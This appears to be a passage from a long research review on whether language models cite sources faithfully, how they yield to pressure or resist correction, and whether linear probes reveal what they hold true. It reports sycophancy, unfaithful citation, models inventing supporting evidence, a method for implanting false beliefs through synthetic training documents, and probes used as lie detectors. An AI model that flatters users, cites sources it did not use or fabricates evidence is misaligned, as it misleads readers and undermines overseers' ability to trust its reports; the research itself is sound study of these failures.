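Many components contributed to citing, and no single one controlled it. Disrupting one could prevent a citation more easily than restoring one could produce it. Matching names provided an important early signal. The question contains the word "Uganda" in both runs, but the model processes it differently if the document has already mentioned Uganda. Copying the activations at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. The activations where the model wrote the answer, "Kampala", mattered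 less than the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that the model computes whether to cite in parallel with working out the answer, partly by checking whether the document mentions the thing in the question.

Strengthening the relevant components by 20% also restored more than 90% of missing citations, with hardly any effect on the accuracy of the answers. This suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate, but van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may share components. The choice of documents also limits what we can conclude about name-matching, because the unrelated documents were about other subjects and a document that named Uganda also answered the question. A document about Uganda that didn't name its capital would have shown whether the model checks for more than a matching name.

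### What the tests can tell apart

A model can pass the planting test and fail the substitution test, or the reverse. Suppose one model reads 1931 in the county history but cites a walking guide because somebody has pasted "the bridge opened in" there. Its answer depends on the passages, but its citation is wrong, so it fails the planting test. Suppose another model learned 1931 in training and cites the county history because it gives that date. Planted words won't change its citation, but it fails the substitution test because it will still answer 1931 if every passage is changed to 1936. Comparing activations could in principle show how both models work, but researchers would have to trace the answer as well as the citation.

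Another test is to delete a document and see whether the answer changes. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed ten retrieved documents one at a time and had a small model answer again. In their worked example, removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. Their measure counts a change of wording as influence, so this is weak evidence that the answer relied on all seven. Deletion can also miss a source the model used. If two passages give the same date, removing one leaves the other, and the answer stays the same.

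The planting and substitution tests from 2026 used open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights, much smaller than the best current systems. The rise with size among the Qwen models suggests that larger models might rely on memory more, but nobody has run the substitution test on them. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave GPT-5.4, a leading closed model, pairs of documents that supported the same fact and rewrote one of each pair, either as plain prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer, without an increase in the total number of citations. When the model answered again from identical material, its decision whether to cite a document changed 15% of the time. Which source the model cites therefore depends partly on things other than the facts in it, but this doesn't show that the citations were unfaithful, because layout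 may also have affected which document the model used.

### Whether support is all a reader needs

A historian who remembers a date and looks up a reference afterwards has done nothing wrong. The duty to justify a claim, as Brandom describes it, also seems to concern the reasons a speaker can give when challenged, rather than how the speaker arrived at the claim. If the county history gives the date as 1931, a reader who opens it has a reason to believe the date, wherever the model got it.

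Abbas and colleagues go too far when they reply that a passage chosen to agree with an answer cannot confirm it. If the model learned the date 1931 from other sources and the county history independently gives the same date, the agreement is some evidence that both are right. Their objection is stronger when the retrieved passages disagree, because a model that chooses a page to match the date it learned would skip the publisher's correction and cite the old history.

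Support is also less helpful to readers who don't open the cited page. They may take the citation as a sign that the model consulted the source and would have answered differently if the source had said something else. Wallat and colleagues add that in law and medicine, where documents are complicated, even readers who open the source may struggle to judge whether it supports the answer.

Faithfulness matters most because sources change. Correcting a page corrects the model's answer only if the answer depends on that page. The substitution test with small changes resembles such a correction, for example from 1931 to 1936. In the two models that Abbas and colleagues tested this way, 4.6% and 8.5% of claims didn't change with the source. A citation that fits the answer can therefore meet the requirement to show grounds without assuring readers that the system will withdraw the claim when those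 grounds fail.

### Rewards for faithful citation

Rewards for citing usually depend on whether the cited text supports the claim, as in *DR Tulu* (2025), or on whether the agent retrieved the cited passage, as in the reward Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose in *HERALD*. A model can earn either reward by citing a passage it didn't use to produce its answer.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, designed a reward that comes closer to measuring use. Let $r$ be a statement, $C$ everything the model read and $E$ the sentences it cites. The reward adds a test of necessity, which measures how much less probable the statement becomes without the cited sentences, to a test of sufficiency, which measures how well its probability holds up with only those sentences:

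$$\underbrace{\log p(r\mid C)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E)}_{\text{necessity}}+\underbrace{\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C)}_{\text{sufficiency}}=\log\frac{p(r\mid E)}{p(r\mid C\setminus E)}$$

The table gives invented probabilities for the statement that the bridge opened in 1931, with a citation to the county history.

| | Model doesn't know the date | Model remembers the date |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with all passages | 0.8 | 0.8 |
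| Probability without the county history | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Probability with only the county history | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Necessity | 2.08 | 0.13 |
| Sufficiency | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Reward | 2.20 | 0.25 |

Chuang and colleagues generated ten possible citations for each statement, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained a model with 8 billion weights to prefer it. To stop the model from simply citing more, they padded the rejected citations with random nearby sentences until the lengths matched. With this training, and the same selection among ten candidates applied to the trained model's output, the combined score for citation recall and precision rose from 73.8 to 79.1.

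That score comes from GPT-4o's judgements of support, so it doesn't show that the citations became more faithful. The reward also compares citations for a statement the model has already written. If the model remembers the date, citing the county history still gets a reward of 0.25, probably more than citing any other page would, so the model learns to cite it anyway. When Abbas and colleagues used the two parts of this reward to detect claims the model made from memory, necessity ranked claims correctly 59% of the time on average and sufficiency 67%.

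Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tried, planting words during training and penalising the model if its citation follows the planted words. This could teach a model to ignore superficial matches, but it would not penalise a model that answers from memory and then cites the best page.

Rewarding those models for passing the substitution test would discourage them from repeating the original date, but it would also encourage them to say that the iPhone came out in 1967. It would be better to reward answers like those in which Qwen2.5-14B gave the date in the passages and said why it doubted that date. For claims that come from memory, Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model leave out the citation or cite itself. A reader who sees "from memory" beside 1931 can't look up the source, but knows that replacing the county history may not change the answer.

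## Can a model keep a correct claim under pressure and still accept a good correction?

A model that has told a user something can go wrong in two ways when the user replies. It can drop a true claim although nobody has given it a reason to, or it can keep a false claim although somebody has given it good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both errors in four small open models. They asked each model a question and then sent one more message. If the answer was right, the message named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" If the answer was wrong, the message supplied a reference note. The error rates are

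$$\text{dropping}=\frac{\text{right answers abandoned after the challenge}}{\text{all right answers}}\qquad\text{keeping}=\frac{\text{wrong answers not corrected after the note}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

The table gives each model's average over four sets of questions and adds two imaginary programs for comparison.

| | Dropping | Keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Program that never changes its answer | 0% | 100% |
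| Program that accepts whatever it reads | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 46.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The four models rank in reverse order in the two columns. If the only test were for dropping correct claims, Qwen3 would look like the best of the four, and the program that never changes its answer would look even better.

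Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) point out in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that whether a model should change its answer depends on the reasons available at the time. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a bare assertion is sometimes true. When the user in the Aldermere conversation says "I don't think that's right" and the model keeps 1931, the model makes neither error. The bridge opened in 1936, but at that point the model has only a county history that gives 1931 and a user who doubts the date without giving a reason.

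### Dropping a true claim

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose five facts that hardly anyone would give up in conversation: the Earth is round, people landed on the Moon, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and two plus two is four. They pressed eight models available in October 2025 to abandon these facts, then did the same with eight successors in February 2026. They appealed to the model's relationship with the user and raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, but offered no evidence about the facts themselves.

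Every model eventually gave way. Appeals to the relationship were enough to sway the older models, usually within three to eight turns. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected those appeals and gave way only after longer philosophical challenges.

We can't tell from these results how often an ordinary user would see this happen. Sokol and colleagues were looking for any way to make a model surrender, so they counted one surrender in five runs as enough, and they give no overall rate. They also count suspending judgement as surrender. A model that declines to say whether the Earth is round therefore counts the same as one that calls it flat, because both have stopped standing by the claim, even though only the second has told the user something false.

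Most tellingly, when the models gave in, none took the easy option of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument but keeping the fact anyway. A general doubt about machine knowledge applies equally to every claim a model makes, including the claims it is being pressed to accept, so it gives no reason to prefer a flat Earth to a round one. On Brandom's view, such a doubt wouldn't be a proper challenge.

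A user who argues for a wrong answer gives the model an argument as well as applying pressure. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the argument. They instructed a model to write a short case for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, they asked the question normally. If the model got it right, they showed it the case with the neutral introduction "However, this reasoning supports another choice as correct" and asked again. Nobody expressed disagreement or claimed to know better.

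On 2,052 exam questions, the models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their right answers when challenged. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. The experimenters had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models may do better in normal use. Ten-sentence arguments worked only slightly better on average than one-sentence arguments (50.2% against 48.4%). When models were shown arguments written by other models, the choice of challenged model explained 77% of the variation in results, and the choice of arguing model explained only 12%.

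The experimenters also told models that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session. This raised the rate for all seven models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 19 for Qwen3.5-4B. Someone who learns that they once argued for the opposite answer has a reason to recheck their current answer, but not much reason to switch, since they gave both. The message did not mention that the model had been instructed to write the argument.

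All the arguments in this test supported wrong answers, so the program that never changes its answer would again get a perfect score. Shapira and colleagues also varied the source of a claim. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. They also adopted it more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

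In some runs, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer, and the user's claim had about the same effect. Models trying only to please the user should have behaved differently in those runs, so a model that gives in to a user seems to be treating the user's opinion as evidence and giving it too much weight. This error is harder to train away because models need to treat some of what they read as evidence.

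Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted suggestions from users and from credible sources. Half the questions were ones the models had got right, paired with a wrong suggestion, and half were ones they had got wrong, paired with the right one. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. Opus 5's lower rate is not a clear advantage, because it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

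### Keeping a false claim

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a model answers too early. In one of its problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model given all of this at once has to work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the conversational version, a simulated user reveals one detail per turn. A model that is told about the melting last may already have answered "three hours" and then has to correct that answer.

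Laban and colleagues tested fifteen models on six kinds of task, including programming and summarising. The models scored 39% lower on average when they received the details of a task one at a time. When they received the same pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. The researchers ran each task ten times. A model's 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, so the models could often still solve the task. But they did so less reliably, as the gap between their 90th- and 10th-percentile scores more than doubled.

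Laban and colleagues blame several habits, including filling in missing details with guesses and relying too much on earlier wrong attempts. One of their side experiments supports this. GPT-4o scored 59% on four of the tasks when the details arrived gradually, 77% when the user also restated every detail at the end, and 91% when it received the same details in one message with no conversation before it. The restatement contained everything the model needed, so something earlier in the conversation was still lowering its score.

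Without being told that it is wrong, the model in these conversations has to detect that a new detail has undermined its answer, much as the model in the Aldermere conversation has to detect that it can no longer claim the bridge is older than the station.

Newer models still have the problem. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models tested lost between 0.137 and 0.224 when the instructions came in pieces. Retrieval doesn't remove the loss. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had the best scores of any model with retrieval, but it lost an average of 5.4 points in conversation, with significant declines in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and dataset.

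Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. This may well explain how the trouble starts, but it doesn't explain why the misreading persists after the user has supplied the missing details. A model that acts on a misreading for five turns is keeping a false claim about the user.

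To recover, a model has to find the claim that was wrong and leave the others alone. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, built a program that does this for tasks with a known list of possible answers. Suppose a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant notes the reverse. It later proposes an afternoon flight, which the user rejects. The rejection shows that something is wrong but not which note is to blame. The program gives each note a score,

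$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)]$$

where $b(x)$ is the probability, after the rejection, that the user wants flight $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if note $i$ allows that flight and 0 if it rules it out. If 70% of the probability is now on flights after 6 p.m., the mistaken note scores 0.7. The program deletes notes with high scores, asks the user about middling ones and leaves the rest. Across four subjects, conversations that had gone wrong reached the right answer with 46–79% fewer extra turns than with the best alternative. However, the method needs separate notes to score, which an ordinary transcript doesn't contain.

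Some new information should leave a conclusion standing. In *Belief Revision* (2024), Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested about 30 models on both cases, with examples like this one:

- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
- She has an essay to finish.

Suppose a model has correctly concluded from earlier premises that a woman will study late in the library. It is then given one of two further premises. "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library" casts doubt on the conclusion, because she can't study in a closed library. "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library" only adds another reason for going, so the conclusion should stand. Models that were better at revising the conclusion in the first case tended to be worse at keeping it in the second.

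The marking is open to dispute, though. The question asks what "necessarily" follows if the premises are true, and in classical logic she studies late in the library in both cases, since an extra premise can't cancel a valid inference. Wilie and colleagues mark answers by how most people read the sentences, so a model marked wrong for failing to revise may only have taken the question literally. The trade-off is harder to dismiss, because a model that read every question literally would do well on one half and badly on the other without being stubborn in ordinary conversation.

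### What training against one error does to the other

Consistency training aims to stop models from being swayed by irrelevant remarks. Gupta and colleagues tested whether models trained this way could still use a correct remark. They applied all four methods described earlier (BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT) to two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each training question began with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B".

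All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often. In Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the hints' effect, while ACT and AttCT removed about half. In Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of the effect and BCT removed the least.

Gupta and colleagues then gave models hints on questions they had got wrong without help. Each hint named either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the two drops were nearly equal. Across the methods, the drop for right hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 larger than the drop for wrong hints, so if anything, training reduced the influence of right hints slightly more.

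The training data help explain this. Only 239 of the 1,213 hints were correct, and BCT trained each model to repeat the answer it had given without a hint. On 144 of those 239 questions, Gemma's original answer disagreed with the correct hint, so BCT trained it to ignore the hint and repeat its mistake. The same happened with Llama on 114 of them.

Gupta and colleagues tried two ways to improve the targets. The first used the correct answer when the hint was right, kept the model's own answer when that was right, and dropped the other questions. The second shifted the targets towards the hint, as if hints were right with a fixed probability. Both preserved more of the influence of right hints than ordinary BCT did, but reduced the influence of wrong ones less. The researchers had defined a method as selective if right hints lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones. None of the methods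 met this standard in Gemma, where right hints lost 1.26 times as much influence as wrong ones with ordinary BCT, 1.06 times as much with the first change and 1.45 times as much with the second.

The effect also depended heavily on where the hint appeared in the prompt. When it came at the end, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its influence, and BCT made Llama follow it more than before. Hint strength doesn't explain this, because among hints that the original Llama followed equally often in either position, ACT removed 82% of the effect before the answer options and 17% after them. RMCT lost less of its effect in Llama. The same seemed true in Gemma, but mostly because the trained Gemma tended to answer D, which makes a model look resistant to any hint that names another letter. Training BCT with hints in several positions made it work on hints at the end of the prompt, but it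 still weakened the influence of correct hints as much as that of wrong ones.

Right hints lose their influence, but a model may be correct to give them little weight, because "I believe the answer is B" contains no reason, whether or not B is right. A model can treat right and wrong hints differently only by checking them against what it already knows, and these results show that consistency training doesn't teach it to make that check. They don't show that the training makes a model ignore evidence, because the hints contained none.

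Ma and colleagues tested this by training their four models to keep right answers when a user pushed back. Three of the models then dropped fewer right answers, but on three of the four datasets each of them also became less willing to correct a mistake when shown a reference note, at least in some wordings. On a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which Llama 3.1 dropped right answers fell by 33 points, and the rate at which it corrected its errors fell by 54. Qwen3, which had resisted well before the training, dropped more right answers on every dataset afterwards. Training the models only to accept evidence often made them drop more right answers. On mathematical problems, Llama 3.1 corrected 15 points more of its errors but also dropped 12 points more of its right answers.

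Shapira and colleagues found much the same without training the models. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less responsive to credible sources, which the instructions didn't mention. In two small models, they also set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to giving in to users. The models gave in less and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer good corrections. When they repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights it picked were the same. By comparison, two searches for the weights behind giving in to users, run on different samples, shared 70–85%. The overlap between the two behaviours is therefore substantial but far from complete, which leaves some hope of making models give in less to users without making them accept fewer good corrections.

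### Rewarding both

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions, and at each turn generated several possible replies, some stubborn and some agreeable. Each reply got a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer in the branches of the conversation that followed. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. The better reply held firm in half of the training examples and gave way in the other half. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on new debates.

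| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept good corrections gave the best results in both columns. Training only to resist didn't even help the large model keep its right answers, perhaps because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer. On a separate test, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% when the user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?" After training on both, accuracy stayed at 73%.

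This is the best evidence that a model can improve on both errors at once. But the smaller, 8-billion-weight version had learned to pick whichever answer it rated more plausible. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict its decision to switch or not 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the other one. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference.

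That works for trivia, where a model often identifies a right answer that it failed to produce. It would work badly for the Aldermere bridge. If the model learned 1931 from the old county history and has never seen the true date, 1936, it will rate 1936 as less plausible than 1931, however good the correction is. It needs to judge the publisher's notice rather than rely on which year seems more plausible.

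Mixing the two kinds of example doesn't always work, either. When Ma and colleagues trained their models on both pushback and evidence, 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset still failed to improve on both.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, think that such training often leaves out what the model needs to learn. If the examples never depend on how reliable a source is, a model can only learn to defer more or to defer less. They built questions with two possible answers in which a source contradicts the model and states how often it is right. If the model gives its own answer probability $p$ and the source is right with probability $r$, the odds in favour of the model's answer become

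$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-r}{r}$$

These odds are below 1 exactly when $r>p$, so the model should switch only if the source is more reliable than the model is confident. If the source is right 75% of the time, a model that is 70% sure should switch (odds of about 0.78), while one that is 80% sure should keep its answer (odds of about 1.33).

The table compares training on such examples with training that ignores reliability, for which the researchers varied how much weight they gave to accepting testimony. The useless source is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

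| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Resisted bare pressure | Accepted a reliable source | Rejected a useless source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| Resisting only | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Accepting at half weight | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| Accepting at double weight | 31% | 97% | 0% |
| Examples that depend on reliability | about 74% | 100% | 100% |

Without information about reliability, every gain in accepting the good source came with a loss in rejecting the useless one. With it, the model did well on all three, at least for sources described as they had been in training. Across the full range of reliabilities and levels of confidence, it made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64%, but it required about 10 points more reliability than it should have. After seeing only decimals in training, it was right 81% of the time when reliability was given as "correct 75% of the time", but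 43% of the time when it was given as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases".

The examples also helped much less when the researchers trained the model only to imitate the right responses, which left it at 50%. The larger improvement required training the model on comparisons between better and worse responses.

### Judging the reason offered

Yang and Yeung's model relied on the reliability figure a source stated for itself, even when a separate record of the source's performance contradicted it. Anyone who wants to change the model's answer therefore need only claim to be right 95% of the time. Real users and documents rarely state a percentage, so a system would have to estimate one.

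A selective method therefore needs a way to judge the reason offered, and much of that judgement depends on information outside the message. When the user pastes in the publisher's correction, the system should check whether the publisher issued it, whether it concerns the opening of the bridge or the start of work on it, and whether the publisher had information that the county history lacked. A forged notice could be worded exactly like the real one, so training on the wording would not be enough. Retrieval could find the original notice, and a record of claims could show that the date 1931 came from the book that the notice corrects.

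Models can't yet be trusted to weigh arguments as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on data from an online forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Each model was shown a post and a reply, and asked to play the poster and say whether the reply had changed their view. Agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. Some models were too easily persuaded and others too hard to persuade. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

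A good argument can fail to persuade, so disagreeing with the posters isn't always a mistake. But a preference for familiar material is a bad sign in a system that has to accept corrections, because a correction is useful precisely when it contains something the model didn't already have.

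## Is there anything inside the model that corresponds to holding a claim?

A model that gives up a date when a user objects may have stopped representing that date as true, or it may still represent it as true and say something else. If something inside the model keeps marking 1931 as the date of the Aldermere bridge regardless of what the model says, developers could reward the model for statements that match that marker, even about facts that no rater can check. If the marker changes with the conversation, developers may have nothing stable to compare the model's statements with.

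### How a linear probe works

Researchers usually look for such a marker with a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, built one like this:

1. Collect yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?"
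2. Have the model read each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and save its activations at the answer.
3. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true answers and low for false ones.
4. Test the formula on questions held back from step 3.

The probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$ is $\phi(q,a)=w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. To summarise a set of questions, Lampinen and colleagues add up the differences between the scores of the true and false answers:

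$$\text{margin}=\sum_i \bigl[\phi(q_i,a_i^{\text{true}})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{\text{false}})\bigr]$$

If "No" scores 2 for the question about sound and "Yes" scores −3, that question adds 5. A negative margin means the false answers score higher.

If a probe works on new questions, the activations contain information that correlates with truth in the texts tested. But that information might reflect something else that usually accompanies truth, and the model might not use it when it speaks. Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated the first problem by telling Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showing it two questions with reversed answers. The margin on other questions then turned negative. The probe had apparently learned which answer was appropriate, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples, still labelled by the facts.

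### When the conversation changes the score

They then had the model read two scripts in which it appeared to have taken part. In one, it discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. After each script, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but it turned negative for questions about the script's own subject.

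The model hadn't written either script, but a model's only input is the transcript, and it processes a replayed answer much as it would one of its own. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with the model itself, the margin reversed in much the same way.

Other tests suggest that the probe was tracking the role the model was playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung depending on which side the tested model was playing. The scores changed much less when the model had only written a science-fiction story on request. When the chakras script ended with the model criticising its own answers, the scores moved part of the way back.

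Lampinen and colleagues therefore doubt that the model's beliefs had changed. This seems right, since people don't change their minds every time the other side speaks. But if the probe follows the role, it is a poor standard for honest speech. After the chakras script, the probe's scores changed and the model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%. A developer who rewarded the model for saying what it represented as true would have rewarded the false answers.

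The study used few conversations, and the right answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute. The stable scores for general facts also offer limited reassurance, because a user who asks about the bridge makes it the subject of the conversation, and scores did change for claims about the conversation's subject.

### Whether a better probe would hold steady

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, blame some of these failures on how researchers train their probes. They asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They also took the true answer each model gave as an ordinary assistant and placed it after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt.

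In another test, they asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. They compared the scores of "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each number is the chance that the probe ranks a true answer above a false one, where guessing would give 0.50.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
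|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first three probes responded largely to whether the answer followed the model's instructions. The fourth, von Klinski and colleagues' own, tracked what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

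Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on opposite-day examples, which resemble the extra examples used to train the fourth probe, and it still reversed. Von Klinski and colleagues' other models included the same Gemma 3 27B, and their probe scored at least 0.90 on the characters in all three. The probes differ in several details, but so do the tests. A one-line instruction to play a character is much weaker than a long conversation in which the model has already made the claims. Running the newer probe on the chakras script would help to show which difference matters.

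### Playing a character and defending its claims

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares probe scores with whether a model stands by what it has said. The researchers had models speak as historical figures and assert things those people believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. They then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

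Just telling the model to play the character hardly changed its probe scores. The table compares three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. Scores are scaled so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true statement gets 1.

| Training | Rise in probe score of false claims | Defended when challenged | Reasoned from consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
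| Longer training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice that makes the model misbehave broadly | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different claims, including denials of historical atrocities. After the lightest training, the model often retracted a claim while staying in character. It spoke more like someone reading a part than someone making a claim.

Within those lightly trained models, the probe score helped predict which claims they would defend. They defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. This is some evidence that the probe measures something related to standing by a claim, but the correlation was only 0.21. The middle row has a much smaller rise in score than the last row but a slightly higher rate of defence, so a model can learn to defend a claim without representing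 it as much more true.

### Implanting a fact by training

Another way to study what a model holds true is to give it a new fact and see how deeply the fact takes hold. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this by training models on synthetic documents. To implant the false fact that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they first wrote a detailed description of a world where this is true. They had a language model turn the description into articles, textbooks and other documents that took the fact for granted, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

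They measured the depth of the resulting belief in three ways.

- Generality: whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.
- Robustness: whether the fact survives challenge. They told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
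- Internal representation: whether a probe trained on ordinary facts scores the implanted one as true.

Models usually kept asserting the plausible facts, which included invented recent events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, and technical claims that sound right to most people. In the debate, they often defended these facts with details from the synthetic documents. More reasoning didn't correct the false facts either. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on the cake fact wrote that 350°F is the common advice and still gave 450°F.

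Trained beliefs that contradicted basic science were brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether the model seemed to hold the claim therefore depended on which task it was given.

Slocum and colleagues also tried stating the fact in a persuasive prompt, without training. The model used the fact in related tasks, and the standard probe usually scored it as true, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. So a high probe score at one moment doesn't mean the model will keep the claim. The effect of the prompt on the probe also fits the studies of role-play. An instruction to play a character barely changed the probe scores, whereas a prompt that presents a falsehood as fact, or a transcript in which the model has already asserted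 it, could reverse them. The studies used different probes, though, so this explanation is tentative.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and searched for any linear formula that could separate true from false. The formula identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of those about events after the model's original training data ended and only two of the five about earlier events. Even when the formula works, the model does not necessarily disbelieve the fact. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the formula detected traces of this wording.

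These are the most informative tests of whether a model keeps a claim, because they check whether it reasons from the claim and defends it as well as repeating it. They also show that a model can keep a false claim in all these ways. If a developer then tied the model's speech to its internal representation, the false claim would be harder to remove.

### Edited opinions and missing reasons

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, edited two small models to change their output about politicians' recorded positions. These positions are facts about other people, so the study doesn't concern the models' own opinions. After one edit, a model generated the claim that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, then generated text that called the claim misleading and described a bill she had backed to ban assault weapons.

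After editing with ROME, a common method that changes the weights in a single layer, Llama 3.1 8B chose the desired multiple-choice answer 95% of the time, but 33% of the time when it had to analyse the evidence first. Its answers to open questions scored 0.99 out of 2, where 1 typically means stating the new position without supporting evidence and 2 means supporting it with evidence. The score fell to 0.91 when a user insisted that the politician was known to hold the opposite view. With another method, the same challenge lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.48.

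Cao and colleagues then had the edited model invent evidence for the false position and edited it again to include that evidence. With ROME, Llama's score rose to 1.64, and to 1.21 when the user objected. The other model, Mistral 7B, improved only slightly under objection, from 0.98 to 1.05. Adding reasons for a claim therefore seems to help a model keep it, at least in Llama. But the model had made up the reasons, including the news reports they cited, so a model that can give reasons for a claim and defend it may still have no real grounds for it.

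### Registering an error and agreeing anyway

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that when a model agrees with a user's mistake, it has usually detected the mistake. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output changed when a user stated a wrong answer instead of a right one, and separately when an isolated statement was false instead of true. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the 15 heads that changed most were the same in both cases. Across twelve open models, the median overlap was 67%.

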